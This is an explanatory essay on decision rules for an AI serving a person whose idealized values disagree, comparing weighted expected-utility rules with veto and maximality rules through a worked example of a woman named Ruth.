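# Weighting the possible idealizations of a person's values, or acting only where they agree

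## What are idealizations of a person's values, and why might they disagree?

An idealization of a person's values is the set of values she would have if her standpoint were better in some specified way, such as if she knew more, had longer to reflect, or understood herself better. Each way of improving her standpoint is an idealization procedure. (Some writers use "extrapolation" or "extrapolated volition" to mean much the same thing as "idealization".) Philosophers since at least Henry Sidgwick in 1874 have used the idea to explain what is good for a person. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want, adopted it because people often ask for the wrong thing, and a powerful AI that carried out their requests to the letter could do them serious harm. Perhaps the AI should instead serve what they would want if they knew better. But different procedures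 can lead the same person to want different things, so an AI guided by several procedures needs a rule for how to act when their results differ.

### Asking for the wrong box

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky gives an example of a request that is a poor guide to what a person wants. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but his helper knows that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A does not seem like help, and Yudkowsky explains why in four ways. Fred would be disappointed on opening A and happier on opening B. If he got A, he would predictably look back and wish he had chosen B, whereas he would be satisfied with B. He wanted the box with the diamond and named A only because of his guess. And he would have asked for B himself if he had known one simple fact, the diamond's location. In the essay's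 terms, Fred's decision is for box A, but his "volition" is for box B.

The four complaints are about Fred's happiness, his regret, his existing aim and what a better-informed Fred would choose. They coincide only because the case is so simple. If a drug made him delighted with an empty box, he would feel no disappointment or regret, but he still would not have the diamond.

Theories of idealization mostly build on what a person would choose if she were better informed, but that choice may not suit her actual situation. In an essay on LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author point out that someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up the session times, while her fully informed self already knows them and has no wish to look them up. Several philosophers therefore ask what the idealized self would advise the actual person to do, not what it would want in its own situation. These philosophers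 are trying to define what is good for someone, so they need an answer in every case. According to the essay, an AI doesn't need that, because it can use idealization just to find out, with reasonable accuracy, what a person values.

In Fred's case, idealization corrects one belief and leaves his aims alone, but it can also change a person's aims. Arbital's page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* lists three ways to extend one person's thinking: more knowledge of the facts, more arguments considered, and more knowledge of oneself. Someone bent on revenge against a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. Someone who campaigns against green shoes, and believes he does it out of kindness, might stop if he saw how much of his motive was bitterness toward the people who wear them.

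A modest version of this idea already guides Claude, a commercial AI model made by Anthropic. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following" and accepts a user's reliance on the model where the user would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. But it also warns the model against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. Yudkowsky similarly warns human helpers not to extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree. He thinks people are too unreliable at it and too fond of running other people's lives for their own good.

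One could try to avoid idealizing values altogether. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), which is about humanity as a whole rather than one person, objects that serving an idealized will requires first solving the entire problem of extrapolation. It instead proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which it argues almost any set of goals needs. For a single person, this floor would rule out much bad help, but it would not tell an AI which of two very different lives to help her build, and that is where idealizations are most likely to disagree.

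### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky describes three ways in which an extrapolation can be less straightforward than Fred's, using quantities that he calls ad hoc.

Spread is unpredictability in your extrapolated volition. If you will predictably want a banana tomorrow, or predictably not want one, there is no spread. But if you have a 30 percent chance of wanting one, depending on things that are random, unknown, or too hard to compute, your extrapolated volition is spread across the possibilities.

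Muddle is self-contradiction. Suppose that if you got a banana tomorrow, you would not want it, but if you didn't get one, you would complain that you had wanted it. A helper could predict both reactions perfectly and still have no way to please you.

Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to your present self, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At a short distance, you would agree as soon as someone explained, as Fred would about box B. At a medium distance, you would need long education and argument before the conclusion looked obvious in retrospect. At a long distance, you would find it incomprehensible. In the essay's example of medium distance, Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve, supposedly because Steve hurts people. Fred's real motive is hatred, which he thinks is never a good reason to kill, and a Fred with less hatred would look back on the plan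 with horror.

Of the three, spread is closest to the problem of several idealizations, but it is not quite the same. A 30 percent chance that you would want a banana is uncertainty about the result of one extrapolation, and the example gives the probability. When two procedures have entirely predictable results that conflict, nothing supplies a probability for either. Extrapolating further may not help. Yudkowsky observes that taking account of a person's wish to be better can increase spread if she is unsure what kind of person she wants to become. It can also reduce spread, since someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer. Yudkowsky would have an AI grow more cautious as spread, muddle and distance increase.

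### How one person comes to have several idealizations

A hypothetical woman, Ruth, has an untreated illness and a settled, unremarkable life. She could rebuild that life around scientific research or around a close community of friends and neighbours. What would she want if she knew everything relevant about both options?

Ruth has to learn the information in some order. If she first spends years absorbed in research, she may come to communal life inclined to see it as a string of interruptions. If she begins with the community, the laboratory may strike her as lonely and a little mad. She ends up with exactly the same information either way, but what she wants may depend on the order. Much of ordinary growing up works like this. A chance meeting leads to a book, a move and eventually a set of convictions, and it is not obvious that more information would cancel the effect of the path.

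Some experimental evidence suggests that the order in which people consider moral cases affects even careful thinkers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented hypothetical cases in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The cases concerned the difference between acting and failing to act, the doctrine of double effect (which distinguishes intended harm from merely foreseen harm), and moral luck (whether chance results should affect blame). Order changed the judgments of all the groups to a similar degree. It also substantially influenced which general principles the philosophers later endorsed, which is more worrying for idealization because a person who reflects carries her principles forward to the next question. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise,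 and Reflection*, then made participants pause and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case. The order effects did not shrink. These studies cannot show that order would still matter after the decades of thought that an idealization procedure might allow, but they do count against assuming that training and a little care eliminate its effects.

Suppose, though, that order made no difference. Ruth cares about discovery and belonging, and with complete information she would know how much of each the two lives contain. She might still not know how much belonging to give up for a discovery. On the view that philosophers associate with David Hume, a person can learn from facts about the world how to achieve her ends, but not what to want for its own sake. If that is right, perfect knowledge would do little to resolve the trade-off. Nor would it resolve conflicts between levels of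 desire. Ruth may crave recognition and also wish that she did not, and no further fact would settle which desire should give way. Someone who thinks that there are independent facts about what is worth wanting will reject this argument, because a fully informed Ruth would know those facts too.

Full information is also harder to imagine than it sounds. The philosopher Connie Rosati argues that some choices are about what sort of person to be, such as the choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. To appreciate either life fully, one must already be a certain kind of person. A judge who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that no personality remained to prefer one to the other. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, replies that she shows such a judge to be puzzling,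 not impossible, and that her argument does not apply to accounts that require only as much knowledge as the person is capable of having. The reply seems fair, but an AI would still have to decide how much Ruth should know and how she should come to know it, and each answer is a different procedure.

A person's outlook changes over the years, so a person also has different possible idealizations at different ages. This is the starting point of David Sobel's "too many voices" objection, as crazy88 and the co-author report it. If we idealize Ruth at thirty and again at sixty, the two idealized Ruths may give conflicting advice. Picking one age looks arbitrary, and we would need an argument to show that the idealized Ruths of every age would agree.

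Idealizations of a person's values might all agree if she reflected enough, whichever reasonable path she took, but nobody has shown that they would. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which is about humanity as a whole, declines to assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. Partial agreement is more likely. For example, hardly any plausible version of Ruth would want to spend her life eating bricks, whatever she came to think about research.

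When Ruth's idealizations disagree, it may be because nobody yet knows which life her values favour, or because there is no fact of the matter. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives some support to the second possibility. It describes preferences as having several layers, with no clear answer about which should have authority, and as partly constructed by interaction rather than merely revealed by it. If so, an AI that informs Ruth about her options may also be helping to create the preferences it is trying to discover.

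### Utility functions and a running example

Comparing rules for acting on several idealizations requires a more exact way of writing each one down. The usual device is a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the idealization favours more strongly. It ranks gambles by their average. A gamble that gives outcome x with probability p, and outcome y otherwise, has the value

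p × u(x) + (1 − p) × u(y)

where u(x) and u(y) are the utilities of the two outcomes. Suppose that one idealization of Ruth gives the research life 12, treatment for her illness 4 and her present situation 0. A one-in-three chance of the research life, with no change otherwise, is then worth 12 ÷ 3 = 4, exactly as much as certain treatment. So the numbers record more than an order of preference. They also fix which risks are worth taking.

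A ranking of gambles doesn't fix the scale of a utility function. Doubling every number in the function, or adding ten to each, leaves the ranking unchanged. Zero can therefore stand for Ruth's present situation in every idealization, by convention. The size of the unit is a more serious problem, because nothing in the definition makes one point for one idealization equal to one point for another. crazy88 and the co-author liken this to the old problem of comparing the well-being of two different people. The example below assumes a common unit.

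Numbers also can't represent every set of preferences. Arbital describes a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No numbers fit these preferences, since the number for onions would have to be higher than itself. A helper might ask what the diner would want after learning that her preferences are circular, but her answer could depend on how the helper explained it, in which case she would again have several idealizations. Yudkowsky remarks that human psychology "doesn't run on utility functions". The numbers for Ruth belong to idealizations that have already resolved such conflicts, each in its own way.

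The first idealization is the Ruth who learned about research before community, the second is a Ruth who moved back and forth between the two, and the third is the Ruth who learned about community before research. An AI could do one of four things for Ruth.

| Option | First idealization | Second idealization | Third idealization |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat her illness | 4 | 3 | 5 |
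| Rebuild her life around research | 12 | 8 | −6 |
| Rebuild her life around community | −5 | 6 | 12 |

Take as given that these three make up the admissible set, meaning all the idealizations legitimate enough to count.

Under the weighted rule, the AI gives each idealization a weight, with the weights summing to one, and chooses the option with the highest weighted sum of utilities. Under the veto rule, the AI uses no weights and intervenes only to bring about an option that every admissible idealization ranks above the default, which is whatever happens if the AI does not intervene.

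## What does an AI do if it weights them by plausibility?

Under the weighted rule, an option's score is the weighted sum of its utilities. For an option a and n idealizations, that is

V(a) = w₁ × u₁(a) + w₂ × u₂(a) + … + wₙ × uₙ(a)

where w₁ is the first idealization's weight and u₁(a) is the utility it assigns to the option.

With equal weights, Ruth's AI picks research. The average scores are (4 + 3 + 5) ÷ 3 = 4 for treatment, (12 + 8 − 6) ÷ 3 = 4.67 for research, and (−5 + 6 + 12) ÷ 3 = 4.33 for community. Research leads by only a third of a point, and unequal weights can widen or reverse that lead. The table lists the weights in the same order as before: the research-first Ruth, the Ruth who moved back and forth, and the community-first Ruth.

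| Weights | Treatment | Research | Community |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 4 | 4.67 | 4.33 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 6.8 |

Doing nothing scores 0 under any weights. The score for treatment barely varies with the weights, because the idealizations roughly agree about it, while the scores for research and community each vary by more than five points.

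A rule of the same form appears in the philosophy of moral uncertainty, which asks how to act when you don't know which moral theory is true. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) use "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons a theory gives for an option. To find an option's expected choiceworthiness, you multiply its choiceworthiness on each theory by your degree of belief that the theory is true, and add up the products. They recommend choosing the option with the highest total, provided that the theories share a scale.

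The rule also applies when a person is unsure what is good for them. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) imagine Rebecca, who gives equal credence to two theories of what makes a life go well, one based on pleasure and the other on self-realization. She could have a decadent life with little or no self-realization, or a life of secluded study with almost no pleasure. She could also have very nearly the full amount of both by giving up one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation. Neither theory ranks this mixed life first, but it seems clearly the one to choose.

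The weighted rule uses idealizations in place of theories, and utility in place of choiceworthiness. But it is less clear what a weight on an idealization means than what a credence in a theory means. A weight could measure at least three things, each of which gives the AI a different reason to maximize the weighted sum.

### What a weight could measure

A weight could be the probability that an idealization is the correct one. The AI would then be like someone who is unsure of a fact, and the standard way to act on uncertain facts is to maximize expected utility. A probability of 30 percent would describe the AI's uncertainty, since the idealization itself either is or isn't correct. MacAskill and colleagues defend assigning probabilities to moral theories with the example of the thousandth digit of π. That digit isn't random, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to ten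 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it's a 7.

MacAskill and Ord also imagine a woman who won't eat any animal that is a person, but isn't sure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she is unsure about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person, and it would be strange if she had to find out before deciding whether to eat one. Ruth's AI may be in much the same position, unable to tell whether it lacks a fact about Ruth's psychology or a principle about which kind of reflection counts. The argument doesn't strictly require averaging, though. They are open to rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes, as long as the same rule governs moral and ordinary uncertainty.

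Weighting by plausibility assumes that some fact makes one idealization correct. Ruth's three idealizations are all legitimate enough to count, so a further fact would have to single one out. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) doubts that idealization can provide a privileged standard of value without strong empirical assumptions, and indeterminacy is one of the problems he raises. If no such fact exists, a probability of 0.5 for the research-first Ruth doesn't measure any uncertainty about which idealization is correct.

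Alternatively, a weight could be the share of simulated reflections that end in a given idealization. Suppose the AI simulates a thousand Ruths thinking things through, and 500, 300 and 200 of them end up with the three sets of values. These shares are predictions, like Yudkowsky's 30 percent chance of wanting a banana. If Ruth is really going to reflect in this way, and the simulations sample her possible futures fairly, the weighted sum estimates how well each option would suit her afterwards, on average, which is a good reason to use it. But the shares depend on how the programmers set up the simulations. If they start more of the simulated Ruths in a laboratory, research may gain weight even though the real Ruth hasn't changed.

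Even an accurate prediction of what someone will want is not always a good enough reason to bring it about now. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 percent probability that humanity's unimaginably distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't comprehend. He thinks this may not be a good reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake today, but is probably a good reason to stop them from destroying existing cheesecakes. A weighted sum treats promoting something and protecting it alike, unless the utilities already distinguish between them.

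Ruth could also set the weights herself, by deciding how much authority each idealization should have over her life. The AI would then be following her instructions, and would need neither a fact about which idealization is correct nor a forecast. But it couldn't infer from her weights that it should add up utilities. If Ruth gives half the authority to the research-first idealization, she might mean that it should prevail in half of her decisions, or that the AI should draw lots. She would also be setting the weights in her present ignorance. If the AI idealized her before asking, it would have to choose a procedure for that too.

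The three meanings can lead to different choices for the same person. Suppose the simulations give shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The AI discovers that a flattering supervisor won over many of the research-first Ruths, so it thinks their conclusion is less likely to be correct than its share suggests, and it gives the three conclusions probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Ruth wants all three idealizations to have equal authority. The AI chooses research by a wide margin if it uses the shares as weights, community if it uses the probabilities, and research by a third of a point if it uses Ruth's own weights. So an instruction to weight idealizations "by plausibility" is incomplete until someone defines plausibility, and they would still have to justify the particular numbers.

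### The need for a common scale

The calculations so far have assumed that a point is worth the same in every idealization. Suppose someone triples all the utilities of the community-first Ruth, so that treatment has 15, research −18 and community 36. The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so the new numbers describe the same idealization. At equal weights, however, research now scores 0.67 and community 12.33, so the AI switches from research to community. An increase of only 6 percent would also have made it switch.

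Adding a constant to an idealization's utilities doesn't change the AI's choice, because it raises every option's score by the same amount. Only the size of the unit matters, and changing it has the same effect as changing the weights. Tripling the community-first Ruth's utilities at equal weights leads to the same choices as keeping her original utilities and using weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. An AI could therefore give three idealizations equal weights and still heavily favour one of them.

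Sometimes a common unit is easy to find. MacAskill and Ord compare a utilitarian theory that counts everyone's wellbeing with one that counts everyone's except Richard Nixon's. The two theories agree about the value of everyone else's wellbeing. Ruth's idealizations are all versions of her, and they may also have a lot in common. If they all dislike toothache, perhaps the AI could set the unit so that a toothache is equally bad for each.

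Apparent agreement about a unit can mislead, though. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. On both theories, saving two people with equally good lives is twice as good as saving one, so saving a life looks like a natural unit. But in one version of the calculation, where a drug gives each person nine more years, the exchange rate depends on how long they have already lived. One prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units if they have lived for 16 years, and nearly twice as many if they have lived for 64. Toothache would fail as a unit in the same way if Ruth's idealizations disagreed about how much worse a severe toothache is than a mild one.

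Another problem is that the weighted sum depends on whether the community-first Ruth loves community more than the research-first Ruth does or loves research less, even though her ranking of gambles is the same either way. MacAskill and colleagues work through a similar case, about a man who might be wrong to eat chicken. On the view he is considering, the reasons against eating animals are just as weighty as the reasons of self-interest that he ordinarily ranks far above them. He could get there by raising the importance of the animals or by lowering his own. Eating the chicken scores −9,900 if he raises theirs and −0.99 if he lowers his own.

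One proposed remedy is variance normalization, which gives each idealization's utilities the same spread. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) defend it in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. The AI calculates the variance of each idealization's utilities, which is their average squared distance from their mean, and divides the utilities by its square root. For Ruth's four options at equal weights, this gives research 1.22, community 1.00 and treatment 0.80. Tripling one idealization's utilities no longer changes the result, because the division cancels it out.

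The main difficulty is deciding which options to measure the spread over. If the AI uses only the options currently available, adding or removing one can reverse the ranking of the others. If it uses every option Ruth might ever face, it needs a prior probability for each. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the first approach, while the paper on normalization favors the second, although MacAskill and Ord co-wrote both works. Armstrong (2018), in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, writes that his earlier work with them failed in a certain sense.

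Equalizing spread is meant to give every theory an "equal say", so that a theory's influence depends on its credibility and not on an arbitrary choice of units. This makes most sense if there is no fact about how the units compare. If the community-first Ruth does care more intensely than the others, variance normalization discards that information, and it is unclear whether Ruth would want that. Fairness to several people is a familiar idea, but it is hard to see what would be unfair about one of Ruth's possible outlooks having more influence because more is at stake on it.

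### Reasons to use the weighted rule

An AI that responds to these problems by following only the idealization with the highest weight would ignore how wrong an act is according to the others. MacAskill and Ord describe someone who is 51 percent confident in one theory and 49 percent confident in another. The first theory permits an act and holds that the alternative is only slightly wrong, but the second holds that the act is gravely wrong. Going ahead with the act because of a 2-point difference in confidence seems reckless.

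The same thing can happen to Ruth. Suppose the AI drops the idealization that moved back and forth, and gives the research-first Ruth a weight of 0.51 and the community-first Ruth 0.49. If it followed only the heavier one, it would choose research, which the other considers worse than her present life. Under the weighted rule, treatment scores 4.49, community 3.33 and research 3.18, so the AI chooses treatment, which neither idealization ranks first but both rank well above doing nothing. This sensitivity to stakes is one of the rule's main attractions, but it also lets an idealization with a tiny weight and enormous utilities determine the choice.

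If the AI follows the heaviest idealization, its choice also depends on how finely it divides the idealizations. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the community-first Ruth is the heaviest, so the AI chooses community. Now suppose it divides her into two versions, weighted 0.25 each, that differ only in their taste for choral music. The Ruth who moved back and forth is now the heaviest, at 0.3, and the AI switches to research. The weighted sum doesn't change, because the two versions together contribute as much as the undivided one did.

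The AI could compare options in pairs and choose the one in each pair favored by idealizations with more total weight. MacAskill and Ord show how this goes wrong for Ursula, who divides her credence almost equally among three theories that rank her four options differently.

| Theory | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A′ | C | B |
| Second | C | B | A | A′ |
| Third | B | A | A′ | C |

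Ursula starts with A. Two theories favour B over A, so she swaps. Two favour C over B, and then two favour A′ over C, so she swaps twice more. She ends up with A′, which all three theories rank below A. The weighted rule can't produce this sequence as long as the weights and the scale stay fixed, because each option has a single score and every swap must be to a higher-scoring option. If the AI recalculates the scale for each new set of options, as one version of variance normalization requires, cycles become possible again.

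The weighted rule also always gives an answer, however badly the idealizations disagree, because any two scores can be compared. Yudkowsky instead wanted a young AI to leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down safely, rather than guess, when its extrapolation becomes too chaotic. Which approach is better depends on what happens while the AI waits. If Ruth's illness is getting worse, waiting could do her serious harm. But at equal weights, an AI following the rule would rebuild her whole life because that option scores a third of a point higher.

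But the AI need not act at once under this rule. If the weights are probabilities, the AI can use Bayes' theorem to update them on new evidence, and it can calculate beforehand how much that evidence would be worth. At equal weights, choosing now gives an expected 4.67. If the AI could first learn which idealization was correct, it would choose research in two cases, worth 12 and 8, and community in the third, worth 12. The average is 10.67, so the information is worth 6 points, more than treating Ruth's illness. The whole gain comes from the third case, where the AI would switch from research to community.

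Real evidence is less reliable. Suppose Ruth spends a month living in a close community, and the AI expects her reaction to have an 80 percent chance of correctly indicating whether the community-first idealization is right. A favourable reaction would raise that idealization's probability from one third to two thirds, and the AI would choose community, with an expected value of 8.17. An unfavourable reaction would lower it to one ninth, and the AI would choose research, with an expected value of 8.22. Since the AI expects a favourable reaction 40 percent of the time, the trial month is worth about 3.5 points before subtracting for its drawbacks. The same kind of calculation can give an AI a reason to let a person correct it or switch it off, as in a model called the off-switch game.

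Evidence about a moral question can be worth nothing if it isn't reliable enough. MacAskill and colleagues imagine the head of a foundation who has 10 million dollars to give either to malaria prevention or to a campaign to improve conditions for hens. She thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that the hens' conditions matter morally, but if they do, the campaign would do 38 times as much good as malaria prevention. Knowing for certain whether they matter would be worth 3.7 million dollars to her. If the balance of philosophical argument is right 90 percent of the time, consulting it is worth about 2.3 million dollars. At 75 percent, it is worth about 300,000 dollars, and at 70 percent nothing, because she would give the money to malaria prevention whatever the philosophers concluded.

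These calculations work only if each weight is the probability that an idealization is correct. If the weights are shares of simulated reflections, the AI can run more simulations to measure the shares more accurately, or watch which idealization the real Ruth is moving toward, but neither would show which one is correct. If they are grants of authority, the AI can ask Ruth whether she has changed her mind. If all three idealizations are legitimate answers, the information that seemed to be worth 6 points doesn't exist.

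## What does an AI do if it acts only where they agree?

An AI that has no good way to weight the idealizations can still act on their agreement, ranking one option above another only if every admissible idealization does. Ruth's four options make six pairs, and her idealizations agree about only one, that treating her illness is better than doing nothing. They disagree about the other five, including whether either of the new lives would be better than her present one. So a rule for acting on agreement must also cover what the AI may do when the idealizations disagree, and the main rules differ on this in ways that lead to opposite results for Ruth.

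### Preferences with gaps

Standard utility theory assumes that, of any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Economists call this the completeness axiom. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory, found it "very dubious" whether the assumption was appropriate. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version of the theory that drops it. He found completeness hard to accept even as a standard for how people ought to choose.

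A single utility function can't represent preferences with gaps, because any two numbers can be compared. A set of functions can. On the definition in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021), a set of utility functions represents someone's preferences if she considers x at least as good as y exactly when

u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in the set.

One of Aumann's original theorems was false as stated. In a correction, Aumann (1964) showed that it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, as Ruth's three do. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) later proved in general that if someone's preferences over gambles satisfy the other axioms, including a continuity condition, some set of utility functions represents those preferences.

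These theorems start with one person's incomplete preferences and derive a set of utility functions, whereas Ruth's AI starts with a set of idealizations and derives an incomplete ranking. In both cases, the ranking is what a family of complete rankings would unanimously accept, as *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) puts it. The set that represents a given ranking is only "essentially" unique. For example, if the AI added a fourth idealization whose utilities were the average of the other three, the points of agreement would stay the same, because an option that scores higher than another on all three also scores higher on their average.

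People often associate the economist Amartya Sen with the idea of ranking options by what several orderings share. *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* (Bradley 2015) applies this idea to a person with imprecise credences, whose beliefs are a set of probability functions instead of one. Each function gives a ranking of the options by expected utility, and one option dominates another if it does at least as well on every ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee whose members together represent one person's opinions. It also reports the philosopher Isaac Levi's view that an individual can be in conflict in the same way as a group. Most of the rules for acting on agreement come from this work on beliefs, but they carry over to idealizations, which also give several rankings of the same options.

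### Three rules and their verdicts

The veto rule descends from the economist Truman Bewley's work in the 1980s. His *Knightian Decision Theory* dropped the assumption of completeness and added one of inertia, that a person accepts an alternative only if she prefers it to the status quo. She has several probability functions, and she prefers an alternative only if it is better under all of them. Replacing the probabilities with idealizations and the status quo with the default gives the veto rule. Hill (2018) notes that economists who study why people stick with the status quo still use incomplete preferences.

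Of Ruth's four options, treatment is the only intervention this rule permits. Her idealizations give it 4, 3 and 5, against 0 for the default. The rule excludes research because the community-first Ruth gives it −6, and community because the research-first Ruth gives it −5. A single score below the default excludes an option, however much the other idealizations would gain.

This rule favors the status quo, which needs a defense. The central problem of *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), the published version of Bewley's paper, is to make this inertia precise and defend its rationality. Inertia is arguably easier to defend for an AI than for a person making her own choices. Someone who rearranges another person's life owes her a justification, and it is a strong justification that the change is an improvement according to every legitimate idealization. But the rule covers only when the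 AI may intervene, so an AI that left Ruth ill wouldn't break it unless its designers added a duty to make unanimous improvements. The rule also doesn't determine which of two such improvements to make. If Ruth could also have a part-time research fellowship, with scores of 6, 4 and 1, the AI could offer her either that or treatment.

The undominated rule treats the default like any other option. It rules out an option only if every idealization ranks the same alternative above it. The statistician Peter Walley calls this maximality. It rules out only one of Ruth's options, doing nothing, because all three idealizations prefer treatment. Sen's *Reason and Justice* distinguishes a maximal option, which no other option is better than, from an optimal one, which is at least as good as every other. Ruth has three maximal options and no optimal one. An AI that insisted on an optimal option would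 have nothing to choose, which is why Bradley thinks maximality is more useful when rankings are incomplete.

Levi proposed a stricter test, E-admissibility, which permits an option only if it is best under at least one member of the set. The research-first Ruth and the Ruth who moved back and forth both rank research first, and the community-first Ruth ranks community first. Two of them rank treatment second and one ranks it third, so a rule like this excludes treatment if it is applied to these three idealizations alone.

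| Option | Veto rule | Undominated rule | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Default | Excluded | Excluded |
| Treat her illness | Permitted | Permitted | Excluded |
| Rebuild her life around research | Excluded | Permitted | Permitted |
| Rebuild her life around community | Excluded | Permitted | Permitted |

The veto rule and E-admissibility permit no intervention in common. The undominated rule permits treatment because the idealizations don't all rank the same option above it. The community-first Ruth prefers community to treatment, and the other two prefer research.

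### Should the AI exclude a compromise?

Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, uses a disagreement about the Iraq War to defend E-admissibility. George most prefers staying the course, then withdrawing in phases, then leaving at once. Tony ranks them in the reverse order. If their two views are the only permissible ones, Levi forbids the phased withdrawal because it is best on neither. He thinks maximality, which allows it, relaxes the standards of rational choice too far.

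If an option isn't best under any single view, that is a weak reason to reject it, because the same is often true of sensible hedges, such as Rebecca's mixed life of pleasure and study.

A better reason is that a lottery can sometimes beat the compromise. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, considers bets on a coin whose chance of landing heads is somewhere between 28 and 70 percent. A safe bet pays 2.35 either way. Another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a third pays nothing on heads and 4 on tails. The safe bet is maximal, but it doesn't have the highest expected payoff at any probability in the range. If you use a random device to take the 3-or-2 bet with 80 percent probability and the 0-or-4 bet with 20 percent, you can expect 2.4 whichever way the coin lands, which is more than the safe bet pays. Troffaes suggests that perhaps we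 shouldn't count the safe bet as optimal.

Ruth's treatment passes this test. A lottery between research and community is at least as good as treatment for the research-first Ruth only if research has a probability of at least 53 percent, and for the community-first Ruth only if that probability is at most 39 percent. No lottery meets both conditions, so the best argument against compromises doesn't apply to treatment.

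Levi himself would probably allow treatment after all, since he holds that if two probability or utility functions are permissible, so are all their weighted averages. If the research-first and community-first Ruths each have half the weight, treatment scores 4.5, community 3.5 and research 3. But an AI that reasons this way is using weights again, though it considers a whole set of weightings instead of choosing one.

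Without the averages, whether E-admissibility permits an option also depends, oddly, on what else is available. If the AI can only treat Ruth or offer her research, it may treat her, because the community-first Ruth thinks treatment is better than research. If it can only treat her or offer her community, it may treat her because the research-first Ruth thinks treatment is better than community. But if all three options are available, it may not treat her. Bradley gives a similar example with bets and counts it against the rule. If you would be willing to order steak when the only alternative is fish, and also when it is chicken, you should be willing to order it when all three are on the menu. Levi accepts that what is permissible depends heavily on the alternatives. But this dependence is hard to accept for an AI that is supposed to act on agreement, because having two divisive options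 available would stop it from making the one change that all of Ruth's idealizations welcome.

### Agreement needs no common scale

Tripling the community-first Ruth's utilities, which changed the weighted rule's choice, makes no difference to any of the rules based on agreement, because her scores stay in the same order and on the same sides of zero. The AI compares options using one idealization's scores at a time, so it never has to work out how many of one Ruth's points equal one of another's.

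*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) defines both maximality and E-admissibility for a set of utility functions that an AI learns from a person's choices. The choices determine each function only up to an increasing transformation (any change to its numbers that keeps them in the same order). This would be a serious problem if the AI had to add the functions together, but it doesn't affect which options the two rules permit.

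The AI does need each idealization's own scale when an option is a gamble. Suppose Ruth's treatment either succeeds or causes complications that each idealization scores at −20. At a 90 percent chance of success, its expected scores are 1.6, 0.7 and 2.5, so the veto rule permits it. At 85 percent, they are 0.4, −0.45 and 1.25, so the Ruth who moved back and forth vetoes it.

The veto rule also lets the AI toss a coin between two lives even though it may choose neither outright. A coin toss between research and community has expected scores of 3.5, 7 and 3, which are all better than the default, so each idealization would accept it beforehand. But once the coin has landed, one of them will prefer the default to the result. If the AI then applies the veto rule again, it can't act on the result.

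The AI could also be wrong about a ranking. Suppose the research-first Ruth gives some small improvement a score of 1, and the other two are indifferent to it. A looser veto rule would let the AI go ahead, since nobody objects. But if the AI has overestimated the community-first Ruth's score by even a hundredth of a point, she does object. *Rational Preference and Rationalizable Choice* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Giarlotta and colleagues, 2016) points out that an arbitrarily small error can undo a preference in this way. It avoids the problem by requiring a strict improvement on every member of the set before one option must always be chosen over another. The veto rule has the same requirement, so even an indifferent idealization can block a change.

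### How much depends on the default

So far the default has been Ruth's present life, which every idealization scores at 0. If something else would happen without the AI, the veto rule can permit far more or far less. The table lists the default's scores in the usual order, from the research-first Ruth to the community-first Ruth.

| What happens if the AI does not intervene | Scores for the default | Interventions the veto rule permits |
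|---|---|---|
| Ruth's life stays as it is | 0, 0, 0 | Treatment |
| Her illness becomes disabling | −8, −8, −8 | Treatment, research, community |
| She begins the research life | 12, 8, −6 | None |
| She begins the communal life | −5, 6, 12 | None |

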